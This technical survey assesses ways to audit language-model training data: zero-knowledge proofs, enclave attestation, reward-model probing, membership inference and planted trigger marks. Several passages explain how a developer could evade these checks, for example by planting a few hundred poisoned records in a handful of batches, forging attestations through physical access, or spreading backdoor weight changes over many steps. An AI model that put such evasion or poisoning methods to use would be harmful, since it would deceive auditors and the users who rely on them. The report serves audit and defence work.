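The researchers' main reason for developing it still applies to language models, however. A developer that picks the random seed for training can bias the model even if it then performs every step correctly. For example, it could train with 50 seeds and keep the model that most favours its own products. The protocol in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* still allows some of this, because the developer adds a number of its choice to the hash that determines the order of the training data. Using a public random number drawn after the developer has committed to the data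 would remove that choice.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, also leave out the training steps, but for language models. In their scheme, an authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset, including the root of a tree built over the records. The developer fine-tunes a model on the data. With each answer to a user, it then supplies a proof of four facts:

- The authority signed the description of the dataset.
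- The developer correctly subtracted the original weights from the new ones.
- It correctly combined the differences with numbers derived from the signature.
- A hash ties the proof to this question and this answer.

None of these facts shows that the hospital's data changed the weights. Suppose the two weights of a tiny model changed by 0.2 and −0.1, and the signature yields the numbers 3 and 5. The combined value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.1. If the developer had trained on stolen records instead and the weights had changed by 0.4 and 0.3, the value would be 2.7, and the proof would be just as valid. The developer needs a signed dataset but doesn't have to train on it. The proof also doesn't cover the calculation that produced the model's answer.

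Namazi and colleagues write that the model "could not have reached its state without exposure" to the claimed data. Their formal definition of soundness is much narrower, since it counts a developer as cheating successfully only if it produces a proof for a dataset that the authority never signed. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B and 800 medical training examples, a proof took about 1.5 seconds on a laptop, a speed that reflects how little the proof covers. The method efficiently shows that a developer holds an approved dataset, but an auditor should not accept it as proof of training.

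### From 500,000 times the cost to a few per cent

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the largest pre-training runs. They cite earlier governance research that put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for such runs at about 500,000 times. They estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and they expect a working proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029.

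Most of the saving comes from proving a small part of the run, selected at random:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a precise description of each training step.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step. A device that the auditor controls separately hashes the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a run afterwards.
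3. The auditor picks random steps, layers and entries once the hashes are fixed.
4. The developer repeats the selected calculations and proves that the results follow from the commitments and match the hashes.

If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries in a table of results and at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing every error is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 1 in 10^20. A developer that altered only one entry in 10,000 would escape the same check 63% of the time, although the other hashes might still expose it.

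The fall in cost looks smaller once sampling is taken into account. Proving one complete step, with sampled entries, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. The researchers' example budget of $326,000 covers ten complete steps in a run of 100,000, plus thousands of narrower checks. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for training. Most of the 2% to 10% added cost goes to fixed-order arithmetic and hashing.

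These figures are estimates, apart from some component measurements on much smaller systems. According to the researchers, nobody has yet proved a full backward pass for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. They call this the riskiest milestone, and a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They also expect the chips to make between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off its changes as more of these errors.

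The proposal covers only pre-training and lists reinforcement learning among its 13 open problems. Post-training runs usually need less computation than pre-training, so proving every step is more realistic, but they also involve more kinds of steps.

### What a full proof for RLHF would need

For RLHF, a proof has to follow the ibuprofen pair through the reward model to the main model.

| Link | What the developer must prove | What existing systems cover |
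|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Each pair and its label belong to the committed dataset | Merkle paths can show this |
| Reward model | Its weights result from training on those pairs | VeriLoRA proves similar steps, but for word prediction |
| Sampled answers | The current main model wrote them in response to committed prompts | Proofs of a model's calculations exist, but the choice of each word needs its own proof |
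| Scores | The committed reward model gave each answer its score | Proofs of a single pass through a model could cover this |
| Updates to the main model | The program applied the scores and the penalty for drifting correctly | Open |
| Final weights | They follow from the last update, and users receive this model | Hash chains can cover the first part |

For the reward model, the developer would have to replace VeriLoRA's loss with the one based on the gap between two scores. This change looks manageable, since the new loss needs only a subtraction, an exponential and a logarithm. But each pair contains two answers, so proving a pair would take roughly twice as much computation as proving an instruction example.

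The developer can't commit in advance to sampled answers, which don't exist yet, but it can commit to everything that determines them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to the seeds that generate the random numbers used in sampling, so that the prompt, the weights and the seed together fix the whole answer. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 as the first word and "It" a probability of 0.7. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Yes" if the number is below 0.3 and "It" otherwise. If the committed seed produces 0.42, the only permitted word is "It". Exact arithmetic matters here too, because a rounding difference that changes one word can change everything after it.

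The proof of the update must cover the score, the probabilities that the current model and the frozen starting model assign to the answer, and the penalty calculated from those probabilities. PPO, a common training algorithm for this stage, also limits how much any word's probability may change in one round. If the limit is 20% and a word's probability has already risen by 35%, the program ignores any contribution from that word that would raise it further. The developer therefore has to prove for every word whether the limit applied.

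Proving time adds up quickly. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Each answer needs at least three passes: one through the main model, one through the reward model and one through the frozen starting model. At that rate, proving one answer for each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's final stage would take about 23,000 hours, not counting the time to prove any updates to the model.

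Two kinds of alignment training would be much easier to prove. In the first, a program scores the answers, for example by running tests on code, so the developer only has to commit to the program and does not have to prove the first two links. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with this kind. The second is DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor sampled answers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* outlines how its proofs could handle DPO but reports no test of this.

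### When the proof also rules out undeclared data

A proof that covers every step and every record between the starting model and the final weights, as in ZKAudit, rules out undeclared data. The developer may have trained other models on other data, but the auditor doesn't need to know about them. For RLHF, this holds only if the proof also covers the reward model's training. Otherwise the developer could train the reward model on undeclared preferences, which would then influence the final model through the reward scores.

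Proving a random selection of steps gives weaker protection, and how much weaker depends on the amount of undeclared data. Suppose the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared. If the auditor checks Q random inputs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate the chance of detection as

1 − α^(−Q)

An auditor needs seven checks to have a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared amount, and 49 checks to have the same chance of catching one that used 10% more than it declared. These numbers are small enough to make a limit on the size of a training run enforceable.

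Small additions are harder to catch by checking a random sample of training steps. A post-training run on a million records in batches of 64 has 15,625 steps. A developer could plant 250 harmful records in four of those batches, replacing declared records so that the number of steps stays the same. To have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the four steps, the auditor would have to check about 68% of the run, so sampling would save little compared with proving the whole run.

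Even a complete proof covers only the training done after the starting model. The auditor should therefore insist on a starting model that was public before that training began, or on a proof for that model too.

Undeclared data can also influence which model the developer releases. A developer could complete 50 training runs with a proof for each, test the resulting models on a private collection of patients' questions and publish the one that does best. The published model never trained on those questions, and every step in its proof is genuine. To limit this, the auditor could require the developer to register each run before it starts and to report how many runs it completed.

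## Can secure hardware give the same assurance at lower cost?

An auditor can avoid most of the computation a proof requires by having the developer run the calculation in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware then signs an attestation, a statement of which program ran and what it output. On recent chips, this protection typically slows a language model by a few per cent and training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%, while a zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning takes over 100 times as long as the fine-tuning itself. But the auditor has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine, who may well work for the developer.

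### Reading every pair with a large classifier

A regulator might want to know whether a million preference labels reward dangerous medical advice. A keyword search can't determine this, so a language model has to process each prompt, both answers and the label. At 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, one GPU would need about 28 years to generate the zero-knowledge proofs.

An enclave can run the same model at close to normal speed. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for testing a secret model on secret questions, and it needs little change to examine a secret dataset:

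1. The developer publishes the Merkle root of its preference data. It also agrees with the auditor on a checking program, and both calculate the program's hash.
2. The enclave loads the program, which generates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The hardware measures the program by hashing it, then signs a report containing the hash, the public key and a random number the auditor has just sent.
3. Both sides check the signature against the chip maker's key and the hash against the agreed program. The developer then encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with its classifier.
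4. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts both, recalculates the root and stops if it differs from the published one. Otherwise it runs the classifier on every pair.
5. The program outputs only the agreed result, such as "fewer than 1.5% of the pairs were flagged". The hardware signs this result together with the hashes of the program, the classifier and the data, and the auditor adds the attestation to a public log.

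The random number in the second step prevents the developer from replaying an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The classifier should pass the ibuprofen pair but flag it if someone has swapped the label, because the preferred answer would then be "Yes, that's fine."

The developer never sees the classifier, so it can't design records to fool it, and the auditor can reuse the classifier on the next dataset. However, a dishonest auditor could supply a classifier that leaks data through its results. A yes-or-no result can reveal at most one bit, but an exact count between zero and a million can reveal almost 20 bits, enough for about six digits of a phone number. The agreed program therefore has to restrict the output and block every other channel through which the classifier could leak data.

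Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B processed 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU processed 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the enclave cost 48 times as much per token. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a processor that wasn't running an enclave. Reading a million 1,000-token pairs in the enclave would cost about $58,000.

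GPUs with built-in protection have made such checks much faster. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model of similar size on one protected B200 GPU. It generated 6,805 tokens per second, even with software that wasted much of the GPU's time. At that speed, generating a billion tokens takes about 41 hours. A classifier should finish sooner, since it mostly reads text, which is faster than generating it.

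### Signed descriptions of data and models

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use enclaves to sign the entries in "property cards", the short descriptions that developers publish with datasets and models. Laminator has four kinds of enclave:

| Enclave | What it processes | What the attestation establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The training data | The data with this hash has this property, such as the share of records about women |
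| Training | The data and the training settings | The model with this hash resulted from the data with that hash |
| Metric | The model and test data | The model has this accuracy, or this difference between groups |
| Inference | The model and a question | This model gave this answer |

The hashes connect the statements, so a customer can trace an answer to a particular model, then to the dataset used to train it and the properties of that dataset. Any number of auditors can check the same signatures, whereas the two-server calculation requires training the model again for each auditor.

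Hashing and signing increased the time needed to measure a dataset by 0.36% for census data and 2.05% for face photographs. These percentages are relative to the other work in the same job, so they exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself. Training ran on an ordinary processor, and a film-review classifier with only two million parameters took 59 hours to train. Laminator therefore shows that the attestations work together, but not that a developer could train a language model this way.

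Laminator can attest any property that a Python program can calculate. For properties that a program cannot calculate, such as whether annotators gave consent, it accepts signed certificates from outside bodies that the auditor trusts.

### Re-checking parts of a fine-tuning run

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that runs the training on ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave only to re-check parts of it. AFTUNE is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to inspect.

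AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the company records the numbers that pass between blocks in both directions and the weights at the start and end of each block, and sends the customer hashes of these records. The customer later chooses some blocks to check. An enclave loads each one, confirms that its inputs match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. One block's output is the next block's input, so the hashes form a chain from the starting weights and the data to the finished model.

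| 2,048 examples, in blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Training with AFTUNE | 76 seconds (21% longer) | 135 seconds (17% longer) |
| Data to store | 146 GB | 206 GB |
| Checking one block in the enclave | 48 seconds | 78 seconds |

The enclave had only 16 GB of memory, too little to train either model but enough for one block at a time. The tests in the table used a simple training algorithm. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, training Llama took 33% longer.

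At the rates in the table, fine-tuning Llama on a million examples would produce 62,500 blocks and 71 terabytes of records. Checking every block would take one enclave 35 days, though the auditor could divide the work among many enclaves. Random checks take much less time. If 1% of the blocks are wrong, the chance that 300 checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

and the checks take about four hours. This is a good defence against a developer that skips or fakes a large part of the training. It is a poor one against a few planted records. With 16 examples per batch, as in these tests, a developer could fit 250 of them into 16 consecutive batches. It might then have to falsify only two blocks, and 300 random checks would find one of them about 1% of the time.

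Jin and colleagues recommend checking mainly the blocks where data enters the model if the main concern is planted data. This isn't enough for preference data, because the label enters at the other end, where the program calculates the loss, and swapping it would leave the first blocks unchanged. Checking both ends at every step would take one enclave about nine days in the million-example run. A developer that expected checks only at the two ends could make its substitution in the middle layers, so the auditor should also check some random blocks and reveal its choices only after training has ended.

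AFTUNE's customers supply the training data, so they can calculate its hashes. In a regulator's audit, the data belongs to the developer, so the regulator has to rely on a root published before training instead of its own copy of the data.

The rounding tolerance leaves less room for cheating than earlier replay schemes did. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor by altering the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But their experiments altered the weights all at once, and a developer might spread the changes over thousands of steps.

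*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies spot-checks to training with differential privacy. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations, while an enclave holds the model, adds the noise and repeats a random part of the GPUs' work. Because the enclave generates the noise, the developer can't choose it to its own advantage.

### Training inside protected GPUs

If all training takes place inside an enclave, the auditor has no blocks to re-check. This used to be impractical for language models because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt every message. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training steps took 8.7 times as long on average on four protected GPUs as on unprotected ones. Steps for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, took almost 42 times as long, and performance tuning only reduced this to three times as long.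 As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described enclaves as suitable only for checks that fit on a single GPU.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's B200 and B300 systems protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them. Asad and Grunseid compared training on eight B200s with the protection on and off. A model with 41 billion parameters took 13% longer to train with it on, and one that uses only part of its network for each token took 11% longer. Storing numbers in eight bits instead of 16 raised the slowdown to 24%, because communication then made up more of each step.

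A finished model ran 1% to 3% slower with well-adapted software and 30% to 40% slower with standard software. NVIDIA's tests on the B300 found slowdowns of 1% to 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both companies have an interest in low figures.

The protection uses only 700 MB of a B200's memory, which is about 183 GB. Total GPU memory is the bigger constraint. Full fine-tuning with AdamW commonly needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would fit on eight B200s with some room to spare. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6,500 GB, more than four times the memory of eight B200s. Spreading the work over several machines is difficult because the protection blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines. The data has to take a slower encrypted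 route through the main processors, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much slower this is.

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, removes part of this obstacle. NVIDIA describes it as a single protected area spanning 72 GPUs in one rack and lists it as "now in full production". The company promises near-native performance, but its published benchmark covers only inference on the previous generation.

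Besides being faster, enclaves could cover the last stage of RLHF, for which nobody has a complete proof system, because they run ordinary training code. One enclave could train the reward model on the committed preference pairs and sign its hash. Another could load that reward model, generate and score answers, update the main model and sign the final weights. The two attestations would link the ibuprofen label to the finished assistant. None of the systems above has demonstrated this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still lists confidential fine-tuning as work to be done, because most effort has gone into protecting models while they answer users.

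### Trusting the maker, the program and the site

The chip maker can undermine every attestation. NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into each GPU during manufacture and runs a service that compares the GPU's reports with approved values. If a maker misused its keys or lost control of them, someone could certify a training run that never took place. A government that doesn't trust American companies may refuse such evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each auditor can rely on the maker it trusts. But each additional enclave that receives the data could also leak it.

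The auditor also has to check the agreed program, because an attestation shows which program ran, not how well it works. A classifier that misses half the dangerous advice gets the same valid signature as a perfect one. Duddu and colleagues note that an attestation for differential privacy confirms that the developer ran the method, but not that the code implements it correctly. The auditor has to examine the software libraries too, since a mistake in any of them can change the result.

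The hardest requirement concerns the physical site. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to servers have broken the attestation of current Intel and AMD enclaves, and with it the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a different physical-access problem that the company also considered out of scope. AMD also patches flaws that an operator could exploit through software alone, such as the one in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

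The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, whose staff have little to gain from tampering with it. In an audit, however, the person with physical access to the machine may work for the developer under investigation. A developer that hosts the enclave could break it to forge a clean result, and an auditor that hosts it could break it to read the data. The best place for it is a guarded data centre that neither side controls. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes recent work that combines the attestation with evidence that the machine is a particular registered one in a secured data centre, which would stop a developer from substituting its own machine.

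### Choosing between enclaves and proofs

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Everything in an enclave | Spot-checks in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for fine-tuning | Over 100 times the training time | 10–13% on eight GPUs in the best settings | 11–36% for language models, plus about a minute per checked block |
| What the auditor must trust | The cryptography and, in some systems, its setup | The chip maker, the site and the software | The same, and that the sample includes a bad block |
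| Where the data is readable | Only on the developer's machines | Only inside the enclave, unless someone breaks it | On the developer's machines and inside the enclave |
| Whether the evidence lasts | As long as the cryptography holds | Until someone compromises the signing key | The same, if the developer also keeps the records |

Proving a simple count of labels takes a practical amount of computation, so the auditor has no reason to depend on a chip maker. For a large classifier or a full RLHF run, an enclave is currently the only one of these options with a practical computing overhead. Proofs and enclaves can be combined as long as both refer to the same Merkle root.

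An auditor that is unsure about the hardware can also check a small sample by hand. Suppose a developer forges an attestation to show that 1% of the preferred answers contain dangerous advice, when the true share is 5%. If the auditor draws 300 pairs at random after the attestation, it would expect to find dangerous advice in about 15 of the preferred answers instead of three. This check would make a large forgery very risky, but the developer would have to show the auditor 300 conversations.

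## What can be learned by testing the models instead of the data?

Even a check inside an enclave requires reading the preference records. An auditor can avoid this by testing the models that the developer trained on those records. These tests measure behaviour well, but they usually give weak evidence about the data, because the same behaviour can come from the starting model or from similar text. The evidence is much stronger if someone planted a random mark in the data before training.

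### Questions for the reward model

The reward model is the obvious model to test first because it learns from the preference data how to score answers. An auditor could submit the ibuprofen question with both answers, see whether B scores higher, and repeat this with thousands of its own pairs. It would see only the scores, not the training records. The developer would have to commit to the reward model's weights first, because it could otherwise present a cleaner model for the test.

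The developer would also have to grant access to its reward model. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), no major industry or nonprofit lab had openly released one by then, so the researchers tested ten open-source reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

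Even models from the same developer ranked the answers very differently. The researchers also found systematically low scores for references to some groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If annotators saw these words mostly in hateful answers and rightly rejected those answers, the reward model could have learned to mark down the words themselves, and an auditor who read the labels one by one would find nothing wrong.

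To isolate one feature, an auditor needs pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers with added length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote the results to remove the added feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. The study's four reward models had all trained on the same public preference data, so the models' preferences could be compared with the labels in that data.

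In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, models chose the list 89.5% of the time. Part of this increase comes from how reward models score answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this gap would add 0.64 to every answer with a list, so the list would win every pair whose answers were otherwise equal. An auditor who counts wins will therefore overestimate how strongly annotators favored lists. The size of the score gap is a better guide, but only within one model, because each reward model has its own scale, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) warn in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*.

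Reward models can also exaggerate preferences in the labels. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, a preference small enough that the labels would probably pass an audit. But on the controlled pairs for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time.

An auditor can also give a reward model an opinion survey. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score each possible answer to questions from American surveys, converted the scores to percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Suppose a question has three ordered answers, which a model scores 2, 1 and 0. These scores convert to 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group's answers split 30%, 40% and 30%, matching them would mean moving the model's percentages by an average of 0.575 steps along the scale,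 out of a possible 2. The model's alignment with the group is then 1 − 0.575 / 2, or 0.71.

Doubling all three scores would leave the ranking unchanged but lower the alignment to 0.57. This may partly explain why Elle found that the level of alignment depended mainly on the model. The groups' ranking was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education.

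An average score can hide opposite faults. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models and found that leading ones favoured sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion but favoured stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies cancelled out, leaving an overall score close to zero. The wording of the prompt also mattered. One model correctly told acceptable actions from unacceptable ones 39.4% of the time with one prompt and 99.6% with another. An auditor should therefore choose the prompts before seeing any scores, without the developer's input.

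### Values that the labels didn't supply

The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested included two that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom", a difference that the preference data can't explain.

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, including the associations that model formed in pre-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced a difference between reward models back to that stage. Across 54 prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference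 training, showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical preferences and settings. The gap between them narrowed early, then stabilized before closing, about a third of the way through training. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 preference pairs seemed necessary to offset it. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's models, trained with a method that preserves more of the starting model, showed a wide gap even after more than 630,000 pairs.

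A likely reason is that preference training mainly changes how a reward model scores the differences that appear in its training pairs. If few pairs contain responses that differ on freedom or love, the data does little to correct any bias the model already had about them. An auditor who finds that a reward model favours freedom therefore can't conclude that the annotators did. One control would be to train a second reward model on the same preferences from a different starting model. A value that appears in both is more likely to come from the labels, though the two starting models may also share a bias if they learned from similar web text.

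Style causes a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the style of the models that wrote their preference data. Such a preference could be a hint that a developer used synthetic answers from a model it didn't declare, but a style inherited from the starting model might look much the same.

### Traces of a subject

The finished model is usually easier for an outsider to access than a reward model that the developer keeps private. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) describes a way to find out what the finished model's fine-tuning data was about. The method feeds ordinary web text to the model from before and after fine-tuning. At each position, it lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists.

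One test model had learned false facts about baking and about comments in program code. Tokens such as "Cake" and "Script" became more likely even in unrelated text. Another group of tokens consisted almost entirely of capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. An auditor could compare lists of such tokens with the subjects and sources the developer has declared.

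The method also picked up about a third of the biases that researchers had implanted in other models. A subject's absence from the list is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. The auditor needs the next-token scores of both versions, so the method best suits models with published weights. A post-training set covering thousands of subjects would probably produce a much vaguer list than one about cakes.

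### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the item and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model has seen it before. For preference pairs, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe an earlier test that compares the finished model with the starting model:

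score = (finished / starting probability of the chosen answer) − (finished / starting probability of the rejected answer)

If the finished model is four times as likely as the starting model to write ibuprofen answer B and half as likely to write answer A, the score is 4 − 0.5, or 3.5. A score this high could mean that the pair was in the data, but the model could also have learned to write answers like B from other pairs about drug interactions.

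To treat the score as proof, a court would need to know how often the test flags a record that wasn't used in training. Measuring this false-positive rate properly would require models trained the same way but without the record, which an outsider can't produce. Comparing the record with texts that the developer certainly didn't use, such as ones written later, doesn't solve the problem, because those texts may differ in subject or style. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) credits this objection to a 2025 paper by Zhang and others, and concludes that such tests can't supply sound proof of use.

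A developer can run a better test, because it can set aside comparable records before training. *On Active Privacy Auditing in Supervised Fine-tuning for White-Box Language Models* (Sun, Wu and Zhang, 2024) describes such a test, which also uses the model's internal calculations during fine-tuning. The test helps a developer measure how much its model reveals about its fine-tuning data, but an auditor with the same access could search the dataset instead.

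### When there is no answer to recognise

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks makes membership inference harder still. The model generates its own answers to the prompts, so there is no fixed text on which to measure a loss. Liu and colleagues adapted 13 versions of existing tests, and most did little better than guessing.

Their own method, Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), looks for a change in how the model handles a prompt. The auditor has the model write eight answers before this stage of training and eight after it, then combines two kinds of signal:

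- The first is the success rate. A model that solved a problem twice in eight attempts before training and seven times afterwards may have practised on it.
- The second is drift in the probabilities of the tokens in the finished model's answers. For each token, the auditor divides the earlier model's probability by the finished model's and calculates ratio − ln(ratio) − 1. If the probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 and the drift is 0.32. If it didn't change, the drift is zero.

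A small classifier learns how to weigh these signals from prompts already known to be used or unused in training. In the main tests, on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, a randomly chosen training prompt outscored a randomly chosen unused one between 71% and 84% of the time. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of unused prompts, DIBA identified 7% to 15% of the training prompts.

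At these rates, DIBA gives stronger evidence about a collection of prompts than about a single one. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 prompts, of which the developer used 100. DIBA would flag between 7 and 15 of the used prompts and about 10 of the others, so only about half the flags would be correct. But a company that tested 1,000 of its own prompts would expect 73 to 154 flags if the developer had used them all, and one if the developer had used none.

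Results also depended on how much the model still had to learn:

| Prompts | Chance that a training prompt outscores an unused one | Training prompts found at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time before and after training | 49–55% | 0.5–3% |
| Never solved before or after | 53–69% | 0–6% |
| All others | 77–94% | 13–28% |

DIBA can't tell whether the developer used a problem that the model could already solve, because training on it changes almost nothing. Its false alarms are also mostly easy problems, which the model got better at by training on other problems. Early in training, detection was near chance. The runs made up to 60 passes over the prompts, so training that makes only a few passes would probably be harder to detect.

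The 0.1% false-alarm rate comes from experiments in which the researchers knew which prompts they had used. An outside auditor would have to train the classifier on a substitute model, and a classifier made for one training algorithm worked much worse on another. DIBA also needs both sets of weights, or at least their token probabilities. Because it also needs a program that checks answers, it doesn't apply to human preferences about tone or caution.

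### Marks with a known error rate

A data owner that acts before training can avoid an unknown false-positive rate. Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 random marks, picks one at random, publishes a commitment to its choice and plants only that mark in its documents. It later tests a suspect model for all 1,000 marks and ranks the results. If the model never trained on the documents, the planted mark has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, if the hospital plants one of K marks and counts any rank up to k as a detection, the false-positive rate is at most k / K. This holds for any model because the hospital chose the planted mark at random.

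Li and colleagues make the marks out of characters that a computer stores but doesn't display, so readers see the original text. They insert groups of four such characters between words. One sequence of groups serves as a cue and another as a reply. The tester later gives the model a text containing the cue and checks whether the output contains the reply.

The researchers planted 30 marks in blog posts, poems and news articles, and fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters. In most tests, 40 of the 1,000 training documents carried the mark. The models reproduced 29 of the 30 planted replies and none of the unused ones in over 100,000 attempts. The researchers report this as a false-positive rate of zero, but with 99 unused marks for comparison, they can only show that the rate is at most 1%.

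The number of marked documents mattered more than their share of the data. With very few, the models almost never gave the reply, so the test wouldn't help a patient with a single letter in the dataset. A developer that knows about the marks can also strip out the invisible characters, although the marks survived six standard cleaning procedures. Stripping them can hide the use of a document but can't cause a false accusation. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the developer used undeclared data, but a negative result doesn't rule it out.

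The method covers supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, the main model isn't trained directly on the preference pairs, so it can't memorise a reply hidden in them. A data vendor could perhaps add a random mark to the preferred answers and test whether the reward model scores that mark higher than marks that weren't used, but Li and colleagues didn't try this.

### Marks that show training took place

Marks can also show that a company used the data it was supposed to. *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, considers a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model and fears that the company will return the original unchanged. The customer adds a trigger phrase to the prompts in about 0.5% of the records and an unusual signature phrase to the matching answers. After training, the customer sends the model ten of the marked prompts and checks its answers for the signature.

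The method worked with seven datasets, covering subjects from recipes to medical questions. For most, the fine-tuned models gave the signature over 90% of the time, although one model gave it only 36% of the time on Japanese news summaries. The researchers also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service on two models, and every trigger worked. They put the probability of passing by guesswork at around 10^−40, based on an estimate of how likely the most common signature was.

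That tiny figure doesn't rule out other shortcuts. The researchers calculate that if 50 of a dataset's 10,000 records are marked and the company must learn half of those to pass, it would have to train on 51% of the data for an even chance of passing. But in a separate experiment, five marked records were enough to make every trigger work. A company that trained on a random tenth of the data would include at least five of the 50 about 57% of the time. vTune is therefore good evidence that the company did some training on the customer's data, but not that it used all of it. It also can't show how many passes the company made over the data or which other data it added. The researchers left RLHF and DPO to future work.

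Regulators would find vTune harder to use than customers do. A customer mixes the marked records into the data beforehand, so the company can't easily pick them out. If a regulator handed a developer 50 marked records to include, the developer would know which ones it had to learn. A data vendor could mix them into its deliveries instead, if the developer didn't know the phrases.

### Rules about what the model does

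Some rules concern how a model behaves, regardless of how it was trained. Testing the model gives direct evidence of whether it follows these rules, and the auditor needs no data from the developer. For example, a single answer that recommends a dangerous combination of medicines shows that a model has broken an absolute ban on such advice. Political neutrality is harder to test because the auditor has to decide which questions to ask and what counts as a neutral answer.

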